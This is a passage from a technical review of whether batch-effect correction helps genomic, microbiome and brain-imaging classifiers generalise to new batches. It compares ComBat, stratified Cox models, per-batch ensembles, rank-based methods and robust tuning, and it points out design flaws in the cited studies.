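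Supplying the diagnoses lowered the AUC, whereas in the microRNA example it inflated it. For the cohort from Kazakhstan, the AUC of logistic regression with ComBat-seq was 0.560 without the diagnoses and 0.308 with them. An AUC of 0.308 means that the model ranked healthy people above patients more often than not. ComBat-seq converts each count according to the expected distribution for that cohort and diagnosis. A patient and a healthy person with the same count can therefore receive different corrected values, and the effect on a classifier is hard to predict. For this reason, Chakravarthy does not treat the result as an upper or lower limit on what correction without diagnoses could achieve. An AUC from a correction that used the test labels can be too high or too low, so it does not measure how well the model would perform in a clinic.

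### A standardised baseline and an uncorrected test set

Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) report in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* that batch correction significantly worsened predictions. They trained models on 140 pancreatic tumours to distinguish two subtypes, classical and basal-like, and tested them on 150 tumours from TCGA. Without batch correction, which they call naive transfer, the average of their three best models had an AUC of 0.961. ComBat, applied to both cohorts jointly, lowered it to 0.870. CORAL, which adjusts how the genes vary together in the new samples to match the training set, lowered it to 0.918.

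But even in the naive arm, the researchers had standardised each gene within each cohort, which is one of the batch corrections that Hornung and colleagues tested. The study therefore found that standardisation alone did better than ComBat or CORAL. No arm used unadjusted readings, so the study cannot show whether correcting the new samples was better than leaving them alone.

The way the researchers defined the subtypes also favoured standardisation. They standardised 50 known subtype genes within each cohort and gave every tumour the subtype whose genes had the higher average, so standardised readings are the natural input for predicting these labels. PurIST, an existing test that compares pairs of genes within a single tumour, agreed with the labels for only 70.7% of the TCGA tumours. It classified 21% of them as basal-like, compared with 51% under the researchers' rule. The researchers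 acknowledge that their labels and features partly come from the same source, but not that this gives standardisation an advantage over the other two arms.

Ju, Collas and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking External Generalization of SPD Matrix Learning for Resting-State fMRI Connectome Prediction*, predicted age from brain scans of 3,743 participants in six datasets. The features describe how strongly activity in each pair of 100 brain regions rises and falls together. The researchers corrected these features with a form of ComBat that treats the dataset or scanning site as the batch and preserves differences related to age.

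In cross-validation on the pooled datasets, correction clearly improved two ridge regression models and made little difference to a neural network. However, correcting the test scans required the participants' true ages, which the models were meant to predict. When the researchers left out a whole dataset for testing, they corrected only the training data. One of the ridge models still benefited from correction, but by less. A corrected model had the lowest average error in two of the six left-out datasets, and an uncorrected model did in the other four.

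Neither design tests add-on correction, because cross-validation used the test outcomes and the test on a left-out dataset left the new samples uncorrected. The second design does show whether correcting the training data produces a model that transfers better.

### The results side by side

| Study | Test on an unseen batch | Without correction | With correction | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
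| Luo and colleagues | Yes, mostly another batch of the same study | Baseline for 120 cases | Better or equivalent in 75–89% of cases | Counts ties as successes |
| Hornung and colleagues | Yes, 33 other studies | Baseline for seven classifiers | Four classifiers improved, three did not | Outcome is sex, which is easy to predict |
| Van and colleagues, GTEx | Yes | F1 0.71 | F1 0.76 | Correction also changed the training data |
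| Van and colleagues, ICGC/GEO | Yes | F1 0.80 | F1 0.57 | Several studies treated as one batch |
| *Benchmarking and optimizing microbiome-based bioinformatics workflow for non-invasive detection of intestinal tumors* | Yes, one cohort at a time | Baseline for four tasks | No significant advantage | One gain, in cross-validation only |
| Chakravarthy, without diagnoses | Yes, one cohort at a time | AUC 0.640 and 0.647 | AUC 0.634 to 0.654 | Only four cohorts, corrected jointly |
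| Yasar and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | AUC 0.961 standardised, 0.918 CORAL, 0.870 ComBat | No uncorrected arm |
| Ju and colleagues | Yes, one dataset at a time | Lowest error in four of six datasets | Lowest error in two of six | New samples not corrected |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | No | Not tested | AUC 0.875 | Correction used the test diagnoses |

Some comparisons tested an unseen batch, included an uncorrected arm, and adjusted the new samples without using their outcomes. In these, correction clearly helped four of the seven classifiers across the 34 microarray studies, and it helped on GTEx. It clearly worsened prediction on ICGC/GEO and for random forests trained on sets with unequal numbers of men and women. It made no detectable difference in the two microbiome studies. The percentages from Luo and colleagues are consistent with modest gains and occasional losses.

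### Why the studies disagree

The effect of correction can depend on the classifier. PAM, partial least squares and nearest neighbours combine evidence from many genes, so small offsets in all of them can add up. Boosting with early stopping ignores most genes, so offsets in those genes don't affect it. Random forests lose accuracy after alignment when the aligned datasets have different outcome frequencies. A study that tests only one of these classifiers may therefore find that correction helps, makes little difference or does harm. The intestinal tumour benchmark used random forests to choose its preprocessing, which may have made correction look less useful than it would have with another classifier.

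Removing a constant offset from a linear score can raise the Matthews correlation or the F1 score, but it does not change the AUC within the batch. Hornung and colleagues used the Matthews correlation, and both microbiome studies used the AUC within a left-out cohort. For Chakravarthy's logistic regression, a correction that mostly shifts each genus up or down in the whole cohort could raise the AUC only by improving the training data, so the unchanged AUC does not rule out a benefit at a fixed threshold. When a study reports only F1, a gain after correction may be one that a new threshold would also have achieved, as with the oesophagus and stomach samples in GTEx.

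In the 34 microarray studies, groups of five new samples were too small for correction, but groups of 20 were large enough. In the RNA sequencing data, where batches held hundreds of samples, limma did better than ComBat. Van and colleagues attribute this to ComBat's shrinkage, which helps little in batches that large. Small groups cannot explain the null result for Alzheimer's disease, since the left-out cohorts had 60 to 171 samples.

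**Mix of outcomes.** Van and colleagues corrected their two test sets in the same way with the same software, but the sets differed sharply in their mix of tissues. The brain-imaging benchmark, in which models predicted age, included an extreme case. One dataset, a study of autism, had an average age of 17, while most people in the others were adults or elderly. When the researchers left it out for testing, the best model was wrong by 34 years on average. Aligning such a dataset with the others would remove part of the true age difference, and correcting only the training data cannot make up for having few training examples at those ages. In the Alzheimer's cohorts, between 49% and 58% of people were ill, so alignment had little real difference in outcomes to remove, which may be why it did no harm.

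Correction helps only if the batch offset is larger than the error in estimating it. In the 50 subtype genes of the pancreatic tumours, cohort explained 1.0% of the variation and subtype explained 32.6%. Because the batch effect was so small, ComBat could help little and could still remove part of the signal.

Correction does not always help, even when batches differ greatly. In the Alzheimer's data, correction changed almost nothing, although a classifier identified the cohort from the bacteria with an AUC of 0.99 and the cohort explained 17.2% of the variation, compared with 1.4% for the diagnosis. The cohorts differed in country, diet and diagnostic criteria as well as in sequencing. Among the three Chinese cohorts, which used similar sequencing, the cohort explained 5.9% of the variation and the diagnosis 2.3%.

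The relation between bacteria and disease also seems to differ between these cohorts. For eight genera, including *Bifidobacterium* and *Lactobacillus*, logistic regression consistently gave a positive weight in one cohort and a negative weight in another. If high levels of a genus predict Alzheimer's disease in one city and its absence in another, this is concept shift. Adjusting the average level of that genus cannot reverse the sign of its weight.

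fSVA looked useful when its developers tested it on random halves of the same studies, but it never helped when Hornung and colleagues tested it across studies. Hornung and colleagues describe their work as a neutral comparison, meaning one that does not aim to promote a new method. They developed one of the methods they tested, FAbatch, and they advise against using it across studies, which makes their other results more credible.

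BARA, the method that aligns reference samples, also did well in a test by its own developers. The test used unseen studies, but the developers chose the number of genes and the share of variance to keep. A comparison by another group, with classifiers and settings fixed in advance, would be stronger evidence.

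## Training predictors that tolerate batches without correcting new samples

Because correcting new samples gave mixed results, another option is to train the model so that batch effects harm it less, then apply it to new samples without correcting them. Parker and Leek tried this by removing the probe sets most affected by batch. Other approaches compare patients only within batches, train a separate model on each batch, replace readings with ranks, or keep the model simple.

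### Comparing patients only within a batch

The Cox model is the usual way to relate measurements to the time until an event such as a relapse. It describes a patient's hazard, the risk of relapse at time *t* for someone who has not relapsed yet:

h(*t*) = h₀(*t*) × exp(*w*·*x*)

Here *w*·*x* is a linear score, and h₀(*t*) is a baseline hazard shared by all patients. For each relapse, the fitting procedure calculates the probability, given the weights, that this patient would relapse rather than one of the others still under observation. The fitted weights maximize the product of these probabilities, called the partial likelihood.

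The method in *BatMan* gives every batch its own baseline hazard, which statisticians call stratification. The fitting procedure then compares a patient who relapses only with patients from the same batch. If the batch adds an offset γ to everyone's readings, the probability for patient *i* is

exp(*w*·(*x*ᵢ + γ)) / Σ exp(*w*·(*x*ⱼ + γ)) = exp(*w*·*x*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*w*·*x*ⱼ)

The sum runs over the patients *j* in the batch who are still under observation, including patient *i*. The factor exp(*w*·γ) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

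Suppose three patients in one batch have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the patient with a score of 2 relapses first. A Cox model gives this outcome a probability of e² / (e⁰ + e¹ + e²) = 0.67. If the machine adds 1 to all three scores, the probability is still 0.67. But if the other two patients come from an unaffected batch, an ordinary Cox model compares scores of 0, 1 and 3 and gets 0.84, so the batch effect influences the weights it learns.

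An offset of any size cancels without being estimated, even if it differs from gene to gene. A change in spread does not cancel, because it alters the differences between patients in the batch. Stratification also discards all comparisons between batches. If 96 patients are divided among 12 slides of eight, only 336 of their 4,560 pairs are from the same slide.

### BatMan against ComBat

The researchers tested the method on simulated data built from the ovarian cancers that Qin's group had measured twice. They made survival depend on six microRNAs, added real handling effects, and repeated each simulation 400 times. The strata were either the slides (eight arrays each) or the larger processing batches (32 to 40 arrays). The table gives the C-index on test data for models that used the six correct microRNAs. The ranges cover several scenarios and, in most rows, versions with added normalisation.

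| Method | No batch effects | Batch effects unrelated to survival in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| BatMan by slide | 0.95 | 0.79–0.89 |
| BatMan by batch | 0.94 | 0.75–0.86 |
| ComBat by slide | 0.90 | 0.75–0.86 |
| ComBat by batch | 0.94 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Variance stabilising normalisation | 0.80 | 0.69–0.76 |
| Quantile normalisation | 0.74 | 0.69–0.76 |

When batch effects in the test data were related to survival, every method did worse, with C-indices from 0.57 to 0.77. BatMan and median normalisation did best, at 0.72 to 0.77. The pattern was similar when the lasso selected the microRNAs itself.

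Adding normalisation to BatMan usually made its predictions worse. Median normalisation lowered the C-index by about 0.01 with slides as strata, but quantile and variance stabilising normalisation lowered it to 0.76 or less when there were batch effects. These two methods probably remove real differences between tumours, since they also did badly without batch effects. Normalisation can also stop batch effects from cancelling, because it adjusts each array by its own amount and the patients in a batch no longer share the same offset.

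The comparison's measure of success favours BatMan. For stratified models, the researchers calculated the C-index separately within each test batch or slide and averaged the results. An offset between two new batches therefore cannot lower BatMan's C-index, although it can lower ComBat's. The algebra removes offsets from the training of the weights, but a new patient's score, *w*·*x* + *w*·γ, still includes the offset. In the two-class example, when half the samples carried an offset of 2, the AUC was 0.92 within each batch but 0.84 when all the patients were ranked together. A hospital that ranks patients from several batches together would get the lower figure. It also cannot get a survival probability directly from the model, because a new batch has no baseline hazard.

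The researchers also used microRNA data from 466 patients with ovarian cancer, 342 of whom had relapsed or died. The samples came from 98 batches. They trained on three quarters of the batches, tested on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. BatMan had a higher average C-index than ComBat with all three ways of choosing microRNAs, with or without normalisation. Quantile and variance stabilising normalisation again made BatMan's predictions worse.

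The batches averaged fewer than five patients. If they were all the same size, about 3% of the pairs of patients in a test set would come from the same batch. If the researchers scored BatMan within batches here too, its C-index covers only a small share of the comparisons that matter in a clinic. Neither experiment included an ordinary Cox model fitted to uncorrected data, so the results show an advantage over ComBat but not over leaving the data uncorrected.

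A simpler method related to stratification adds the batch to the model as a feature. The model learns an offset for each training batch along with its other weights, but has none for a new batch. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) compared this approach with no correction and four ways of adjusting the data, using gut bacteria to predict whether cancer patients respond to treatment. The methods failed, but there may have been no signal to recover, since response explained only 0.7% of the variation in the 118 pooled samples, no more than expected by chance.

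### One model per batch

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Zhang, Johnson and Parmigiani (2019), in *Robustifying genomic classifiers to batch effects via ensemble learning*, train a separate model on each batch and average the predicted probabilities:

*p*(*x*) = Σ *w*_b × *p*_b(*x*)

Here *p*_b(*x*) is the prediction of the model trained on batch *b*, and *w*_b is its weight. Each model is trained on a single batch, so it cannot learn differences between batches as signs of disease. Each batch must contain enough samples of both outcomes to train a model, so the method cannot be used in studies where batch and outcome are completely confounded.

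They tried three kinds of weights:

- **Batch size.** A model trained on more samples gets more weight.
- **Performance on the other batches.** Each model predicts the outcomes in the batches it did not train on, and the models that do this well get more weight.
- **Stacking.** A regression of the known outcomes on the models' predictions supplies the weights, with no negative weights allowed.

The second kind can remove a model from the ensemble entirely. In one version, a model's weight is the largest error of any model minus its own error, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. If three models have errors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the weights are 0.57, 0.43 and 0. With only two batches, the worse model always gets a weight of 0, so the ensemble is just the better model.

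### When the ensemble beats merging

Zhang and colleagues compared the ensemble with merging, in which they pooled the batches, corrected them with ComBat and trained one model. The models used gene expression in blood to predict which people with latent tuberculosis would soon develop the active disease. For training, the researchers drew three artificial batches of 20 people, balanced between the two outcomes, from one African study and added batch effects that followed ComBat's own formula. They tested the models on 399 people from another study and added no batch effects to the test data.

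A random forest trained on the original data had an AUC of 0.685. Merging was better than the ensemble when the batches had the same means and their variances differed by less than a factor of three, but the ensemble was better when the batch effects were more severe. Support vector machines reached this turning point earlier than random forests, at about a twofold change in variance. The pattern was the same with larger batches and with more batches.

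The researchers shifted the mean of one batch down and another up but left the third's unchanged. This helped the ensemble, because it always contained a model trained at roughly the level of the test data. A hospital may not have a training batch that matches its new samples this closely.

To test on real data, they used studies of 120 people from Africa, 44 from India and 70 from the United States. They trained on two of the studies and tested on the third, this time to distinguish active from latent tuberculosis. They redrew the test patients 100 times and counted how often the ensemble had a higher AUC than merging.

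| Test study | Weights by batch size | Weights by performance on the other batch | Stacking weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 97% | 91% | 94% |
| India | 84% | 48% | 76% |
| United States | 73% | 85% | 20% |

Weighting by batch size, the simplest scheme, was the only one that beat merging most of the time in all three studies. Two training batches gave little information for estimating better weights. When the American study was the test set, stacking gave most of the weight to one support vector machine trained on the African study. That model did well on both training studies but poorly on the American patients. The studies also differed in ages, countries and technology, so the result applies more to differences between studies than to ordinary batch effects.

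In *Batch normalization followed by merging is powerful for phenotype prediction integrating multiple heterogeneous studies*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a different form of ComBat, using the new dataset as the reference batch and adjusting the training data to match it. This leaves the new samples unchanged, but it requires a group of new samples and retraining the model for every new batch. It can also fail when the mix of outcomes changes, which their simulations did not test because every dataset had 50 cases and 50 controls.

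In their simulation, one training batch was shifted up and the other down, while the test data were not shifted. Random forests trained on the unadjusted batches had an AUC of 0.5, which is chance. After ComBat, the ensembles reached almost 0.8 and merging reached 0.85, compared with 0.88 without batch effects. Merging stayed ahead even when the batch effects were severe, which contradicts the earlier finding of a turning point. Part of the difference is probably because neither training batch was unshifted, since a forest trained far from the level of the test data gives almost every new sample the same score.

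Ensembling and merging performed similarly on real data. Across six colorectal cancer datasets, each used once for testing, no ensemble beat merging, and both strategies raised the AUC by about 0.1 over a model trained on a single dataset. Across six tuberculosis datasets, the ensembles were slightly better than merging, with or without ComBat. The weights in some of the ensembles depended on the known outcomes of other test patients, which a clinic would not have.

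The choice of training studies could matter much more than the method of combining them. When Gao and colleagues tested on one African study of children, models trained on two other African studies had AUCs of 0.83 and 0.88. Models trained on any of the remaining three studies did no better than chance.

### Using the order of the genes

A third approach uses only the order of the genes within each sample. Suppose a patient's readings are 7 for gene A and 5 for gene B. If a new machine adds 3 to every gene, A is still higher. As with frozen quantile normalisation, a distortion that keeps the genes in order does no harm, but an offset that affects only one gene can. The approach needs no reference batch or group of new patients. But ranks discard the size of the difference, so a patient with readings of 12 and 5 has the same ranks as one with 7 and 5.

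The two-class example shows the drawback. The original score, A, averages 0 in healthy people and 2 in sick people. Gene B averages 1 in everyone and varies independently of A, with a standard deviation of 1. One rule calls a patient sick if A is above 1, and the other if A is above B.

| What the new machine does | Accuracy, A above 1 | Accuracy, A above B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.1% | 76.0% |
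| Adds 1 to both genes | 73.9% | 76.0% |
| Adds 2 to both genes | 57.9% | 76.0% |
| Adds 1 to A only | 73.9% | 71.1% |

Without an offset, comparing the genes lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, because random variation in B adds noise to the decision. The comparison improves accuracy only when the shared offset is larger than about 0.87. A partner gene that varied less would reduce the loss, and real predictors combine many genes. But offsets in real data often differ from gene to gene, which may be why top-scoring pairs, a classifier based on such comparisons, still lost accuracy in Parker and Leek's confounded experiment.

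Koh and Wong (2012), in *Embracing noise to improve cross-batch prediction accuracy*, combined ranks with bagging. They replaced each reading with its rank, drew many random sets of training samples with replacement, trained a classifier on each set and averaged the predictions. They used a statistical test to stop adding classifiers when more were unlikely to change a patient's result, which took about 60 classifiers instead of a fixed 100.

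They used three datasets from the quality-control project that supplied Luo and colleagues' data. The outcomes were lung tumours in mice, the response of breast cancer to chemotherapy, and survival with multiple myeloma. They trained on one part of each dataset and predicted a part collected later, then swapped the two parts. With three training set sizes, two ways of choosing genes and three classifiers, this gave 108 comparisons between their method and a single classifier trained on the original readings. Their method raised the AUC by more than 0.05 in over 60% of the comparisons and lowered it by more than 0.05 in only one. The typical gain remained above 0.05 when they trained on a quarter of the samples. When they assigned the outcomes at random, the AUC stayed between 0.45 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

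The method also improved predictions of muscular dystrophy when the training and test samples came from different types of chip. Changing the chip type is a demanding test for ranks, but muscular dystrophy is easy to recognise because it strongly alters muscle tissue.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from tolerating batch effects. Ranks alone brought a noticeable improvement, but bagging usually improves unstable classifiers such as single decision trees even without a batch effect, and Koh and Wong did not test bagging on the original readings. They argue that bagging helps because random draws tend to contain fewer bad samples than the original set. If 2 of 10 samples are bad, a draw has fewer than two bad samples 38% of the time and more than two 32%. But the average is still two, so this advantage is small, and a batch effect usually distorts all the samples in a batch instead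 of a few. The 108 comparisons also reuse three datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 108 independent comparisons would be.

### Simpler models

A model that uses fewer features is exposed to fewer batch offsets. Suppose one gene averages 2 higher in sick patients and 100 other genes average 0.2 higher, all varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. A model that uses only the first gene is 84.1% accurate, and one that weights all 101 genes in proportion to their differences is 92.1% accurate. If a new chip reads every gene 0.5 too high, accuracy falls to 81.2% for the one-gene model and 50.3% for the 101-gene model, because the errors add up across genes. If the signs of the offsets are random, however, the 101-gene model typically stays about 90% accurate. Using fewer features helps only when the offsets push the prediction in the same direction or when the weaker genes'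 relation to the disease does not hold elsewhere.

Most methods have a tuning parameter that controls this complexity, such as the lasso's penalty, which determines how many genes it keeps, or the number of steps in boosting. Researchers usually choose the value that does best in cross-validation. This works well for new samples that resemble the training set, but it may produce a model that is too complex for samples from elsewhere, as the good results of boosting with early stopping suggested.

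Schüller, Boulesteix and colleagues (2019), from the same group, tested this idea on 15 microarray datasets in *Improved outcome prediction across data sources through robust parameter tuning*. The models again predicted sex, but from 2,500 randomly chosen genes, which made the task harder. They trained on one dataset, used a second to choose the tuning parameter, and measured the AUC on the other 13 combined. They repeated this for all 210 ordered pairs of datasets, without correcting the new samples for batch effects.

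External tuning, which chooses the parameter on the second dataset, clearly improved the lasso and boosting on uncentred data. It made no notable difference for ridge regression, support vector machines, random forests or boosting on centred data. The gains did not come only from simpler models, because with the lasso, external tuning chose slightly weaker penalties than cross-validation did, and so slightly more complex models. The AUC hardly differed when both approaches had the same number of samples for tuning, so part of the practical benefit probably came from having a whole extra dataset.

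They also tried choosing a simpler model. If the best setting has a cross-validated AUC of 0.90, its error (1 − AUC) is 0.10, and allowing 1.5 times that error means taking the simplest model with an AUC above 0.85. This worked at least as well as external tuning for the lasso and boosting, but badly for ridge regression, support vector machines and random forests, where the chosen models were too simple. The researchers therefore used the second dataset to choose the factor, from 1 (no simplification) to 2. This did at least as well as external tuning for every method except ridge regression, where it was very slightly worse. For the methods that benefited, the chosen factor was usually 2, the maximum, so even simpler models might have done better.

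Schüller and colleagues recommend this last version as the default. They did not compare it with add-on correction, so it is unknown whether this version would outperform ComBat on the same new samples.

A second dataset used for tuning cannot also serve as the external test. When the researchers used it for both, they overestimated the AUC substantially. Tuning on one part of the dataset and testing on another did not solve this, because the chosen setting suited that source better than others. If only one external dataset is available, they suggest reporting how well the model tuned by ordinary cross-validation performs on it. This estimate tends to be slightly too low for the final model.
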